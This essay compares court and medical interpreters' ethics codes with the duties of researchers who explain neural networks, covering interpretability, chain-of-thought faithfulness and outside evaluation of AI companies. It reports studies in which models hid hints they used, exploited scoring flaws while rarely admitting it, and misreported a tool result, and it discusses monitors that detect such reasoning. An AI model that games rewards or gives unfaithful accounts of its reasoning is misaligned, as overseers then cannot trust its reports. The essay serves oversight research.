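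The rule doesn't require word-for-word interpreting, which is wrong under the code where it distorts the meaning. If a witness says in Spanish that a car cost her "an eye of the face", the interpreter can say that it cost an arm and a leg. But interpreters must keep the speaker's register, including slang. They must also interpret every statement, even if it is rambling, obscene, incoherent or apparently mistaken. If a witness says that he left at noon and arrived at eleven, the interpreter must say the same. The slip may show that he is lying or confused, and it is the lawyers' job to ask about it.

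Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* adds a sensible limit. If a witness weeps, the interpreter should not, because imitation might look like mockery and the jury can see the tears.

Interpreters must also correct any error they discover during the proceedings, and tell the judge at once if they doubt they can do the job. When they speak for themselves, for example to ask what a word means, they must say so. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay may not depend on the outcome of the case.

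Medical interpreters have somewhat more freedom. Under the code of ethics that the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care published in 2004, they must also be accurate, but they should take the cultural context into account and may act as advocates when a patient's health, well-being or dignity is at risk. The difference makes sense because a doctor and a patient usually want the same thing, whereas the two sides in a trial don't. An engineer working with a model's developer to repair it is more like the doctor, while a regulator deciding whether to approve the model is more like a judge.

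### What happens when interpreters get it wrong

In a 2003 study, Glenn Flores and colleagues counted 396 interpreting errors in recordings of 13 children's medical visits in which the families spoke Spanish. About half were omissions. They judged that 63 per cent of the errors could have affected the child's care. One interpreter left out a question about drug allergies, and another told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears.

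A larger study in 2012 covered 57 visits to emergency departments. Of the errors made by professional interpreters, 12 per cent could have had clinical consequences, compared with 22 per cent for untrained stand-ins such as relatives and 20 per cent when there was no interpreter. For professionals with at least 100 hours of training the figure was 2 per cent. Years of experience made no significant difference. That is what one would expect if interpreters seldom find out about their mistakes, since practice without feedback teaches little. Someone who labels features for years without testing the labels is in the same position. (Flores and colleagues judged what the errors could have done, and did not measure harm to the children.)

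Smaller changes can matter too. Susan Berk-Seligson (*The Bilingual Courtroom*, 1990) played mock jurors recordings of a witness who testified in Spanish through an interpreter. In one version the interpreter kept the witness's polite forms, such as "sir", and in another she dropped them. The facts were the same, but jurors who heard the polite version found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy.

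Explanations of networks have a register as well. A researcher can write that Claude "planned" to rhyme with "rabbit", or that changing an activation at the line break makes "rabbit" a less likely ending. Both sentences can describe the same experiment, but the first suggests a mind with intentions. It would be easy to run an experiment like Berk-Seligson's, giving two groups of auditors the same findings in the two styles and asking each group how far it would trust the model. If the answers differed, the wording would have affected the auditors' trust even though the evidence was the same.

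### Is the interpreter only a channel?

Scholars of interpreting have long complained that such codes treat the interpreter as a pipe through which words pass unchanged. In *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), Cecilia Wadensjö analysed recordings of interpreted conversations and found that interpreters also manage them, for instance by asking for clarification and affecting whose turn it is to speak. A code that calls for invisibility may then encourage interpreters to hide choices they can't avoid making.

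Sandra Hale, who has also studied court interpreting, defends the demand for accuracy. An interpreter who decides what others need to hear makes a decision that belongs to them. The Model Code is also less simplistic than its critics suggest, since it instructs interpreters to use their judgment about meaning and allows them to ask the court's permission to explain a problem. Nevada courts allow exceptions where following the code would hinder effective communication.

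Hale's argument is convincing for interpreters, who start from words that somebody else chose. It is harder to apply to explainers, who have to choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, the method of ablation, and how to group features into labelled boxes before there is anything to report. They can't simply pass on a message unchanged, even in principle, so the most they can do is disclose these choices and let the reader ask for different ones.

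### Keeping the network's mistakes and oddities

The rule about misstatements carries over almost unchanged, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows why. It described carrying the 1, but in the trace one path estimated the sum at about 92 and another determined that the last digit was 5. Together these give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Claude's description is like the tidy answer an interpreter gives the court after hearing a rambling one. It would also lead an engineer who believed it to look for errors in the wrong sums. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and can only make this mistake in sums that need a carry. If the two paths combine in the simple way just described, the network goes wrong when its estimate is more than 5 away from the true sum, whether or not there is anything to carry. For 32 + 54, an estimate of 80 and a last digit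 of 6 would give 76 instead of 86.

The explainer should still keep Claude's description, without reporting it as the computation. The description is an output of the network, and anyone studying how the model talks about itself needs it exactly as written.

A court interpreter hears the witness directly, but an explainer studies the network through instruments that have oddities of their own. For example, the "starts with S" feature missed "short" because of a gap in the SAE. Before preserving an oddity, the explainer has to find out whether the network produced it, and the best way to do that is to intervene on the original network.

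### Commentary, doubts and corrections

An explainer interprets the evidence as well as reporting it, so the rule about speaking for oneself becomes more important. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although its tool had returned 492. An honest report of this case would separate at least three things: the model's answer, which is a plain fact; the NLA's mention of deception at the token where the model answered, which is a fact about the NLA; and the researchers' interpretation that the model was registering the discrepancy and not planning to hide it. The summary "the model noticed the discrepancy" merges all three, so an overseer who doubts the researchers' interpretation can't tell what would be left without it.

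Interpreters who can't follow a witness must tell the judge, and explainers should likewise state what they failed to explain. Error nodes mark these gaps within a single attribution graph, but an overseer also needs to know how often the method fails altogether. An interpreter who could follow only one witness in four would have to disclose that before the trial. Lindsey and colleagues did disclose that they got satisfying graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If they had published only the successes, readers would have greatly overestimated the method, even if each graph were accurate.

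The duty to correct errors needs extending. An interpreter has to correct a mistake discovered during the proceeding, but other people may build on a published explanation for years. A serious rival to Zhong and colleagues' account of the clock method has since appeared, but someone who reads only the 2023 paper won't learn of the dispute. Explanations of a model in use also go out of date when its developer trains it further, so they should name the version they describe.

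### When a network explains itself

The Model Code lists people who should not interpret in a case, including relatives of a party and anyone with a financial interest in the outcome. A model that explains its own answer resembles a defendant interpreting his own testimony. This conflict of interest can arise even if the model doesn't want anything, because developers commonly train models by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly, and an explanation can get a high rating by sounding sensible. This reward is similar to payment that depends on the result, which the code forbids.

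*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how much such explanations leave out. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

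Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Some hints were more worrying, such as a message that gave the answer and attributed it to unauthorised access to a system. Claude mentioned these 41 per cent of the time and R1 only 19 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

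In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

With rates like these, the absence of a hint from the chain of thought is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an answer depended on a hint, and that the model would mention the hint a quarter of the time if it had used it. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the answer depended on it falls only to 43 per cent.

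Later in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got a more encouraging result with harder clues. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from that reasoning text that the model was using the clue.

The two results are compatible. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so its chain of thought may omit the hint. Similarly, Claude didn't need to write any working to add 36 and 59, so its account of how it got 95 could be wrong. But when a clue takes several steps to decode and the model can't do them all internally, it has to write steps out. Overseers should therefore trust a chain of thought more when the task is too hard for the model to do without one. As models get better at doing things without writing, fewer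 tasks will meet that condition.

METR's test also sets a lower standard than Anthropic's. A monitor may be able to tell that a model used a clue even though the model never says so. METR's test is enough for catching misbehaviour, but someone who wants the model's own account to be complete needs Anthropic's.

In Nevada, a court interpreter with a conflict of interest declares it and may stay if the judge and all the parties agree. That seems the right rule for self-explanations, which are easy to produce and often useful. The explainer should label them as the model's own account and say how often such accounts omit what mattered, if that has been measured. The same applies to an NLA whose verbalizer began as a copy of the network it describes, since the verbalizer is closely related to that network.

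### Who should vouch for an explanation?

In court, someone other than the interpreter decides who is competent to interpret. Nevada, for example, has an official list of interpreters and can remove those who violate the code. Nobody keeps such a list for people who explain networks, and most explanations of commercial models come from the companies that sell them. In autumn 2026, two of those companies began giving outsiders access.

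Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The company argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators should therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions, it argued. It also said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should own no shares in the company they assess.

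OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align and control them. The team will also ask whether reasoning relevant to such attempts would be detectable, a question the hint experiments raise too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

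All these evaluators face limits on what they can publish, but they negotiated the right to tell readers about some of those limits. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of the published report | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
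|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; anything learned only from employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm |
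| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models used only inside the company | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

These rights to disclose correspond to the interpreter's duty to report doubts, but readers who learn that something is missing still can't assess it. METR investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full text, the company refused. In the company's letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair replied the same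 day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He pointed out that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's request is reasonable, and courts do something similar. When a hearing is closed to the public, a second interpreter can still attend to check the first. Similarly, a second evaluator with the same access as the first could confirm the redacted findings without revealing them.

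Even restricted outsiders can be useful, because they sometimes disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Critics think assessors' access at OpenAI is too narrow. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the company's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September. But Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, and Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments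 exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce warns that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

Money is another difficulty. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and had to approve the staff. Payment alone needn't disqualify an evaluator, since the Model Code allows one side to pay the interpreter, who still owes impartiality to the court. But an interpreter's fee can't depend on the verdict, whereas a firm that hopes for another contract has some reason to please the client.

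Most of this work concerns how models behave and how companies test them. Goodfire comes closest to checking explanations of a network's computation, since its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. But their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

An evaluator would need to test an explanation before vouching for it. The developer should first commit to the explanation in writing, including which activations correspond to which of its terms. The evaluator should then choose interventions that the developer hasn't seen, run them on the original network and publish the failures along with the score. The evaluator would need access to the weights or to saved copies of the model, which OpenAI includes among the resources it can provide. The developer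 shouldn't have to publish the weights, so much of the commercial objection to openness would not apply.

An evaluator's approval would still depend partly on judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits of AI companies before methods for measuring the risks are settled. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments. Both points apply to faithfulness, so an auditor who certified an explanation as "faithful" today would have to specify which measure it passed, on which inputs and under which interventions.

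### Duties that do not carry over

An interpreter's duty to preserve every element of the source does not carry over, because every useful explanation of a network leaves something out. Explainers can instead state what they omitted, but this is a weaker substitute for completeness because they can't list gaps they haven't noticed.

The ban on explaining doesn't apply to explainers either. The ban on advice also doesn't apply, at least when an explainer is helping an engineer repair a fault and ought to suggest which change would fix it. That ban makes more sense when a regulator is about to approve a model. Under the Model Code, an attorney may not act as both lawyer and interpreter in the same matter. Similarly, a developer's staff who explain a model shouldn't be the only people arguing for its release.

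Interpreters are also supposed to be as unobtrusive as possible. In court, this keeps attention on the witness, whom the jury can see and hear. Readers of an explanation can't observe an activation in this way, and they may easily forget that someone chose the labels if the explainer is unobtrusive. Venuti's complaint about invisible translators is therefore a better guide for explainers than this duty.

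Court interpreters also have a duty to the witness, who has a right to follow the proceedings and be heard on equal terms. People who explain a network's computation have no such duty to the network, and they don't have to present its behaviour favourably.

Finally, interpreters may not comment publicly on their cases, even when the information isn't confidential. This rule would do harm if it applied to explainers, because much of what we know about bad explanations comes from researchers who published criticisms of other people's. Some secrecy is justified, for instance if an account of how a model recognises requests for malware would help people disguise such requests. But the code makes an exception to confidentiality when an interpreter learns of imminent harm to someone, and requires the interpreter to tell an authority not involved in the case. An explainer who finds signs that a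 model is undermining its own safety tests should likewise tell someone outside the team that built it.
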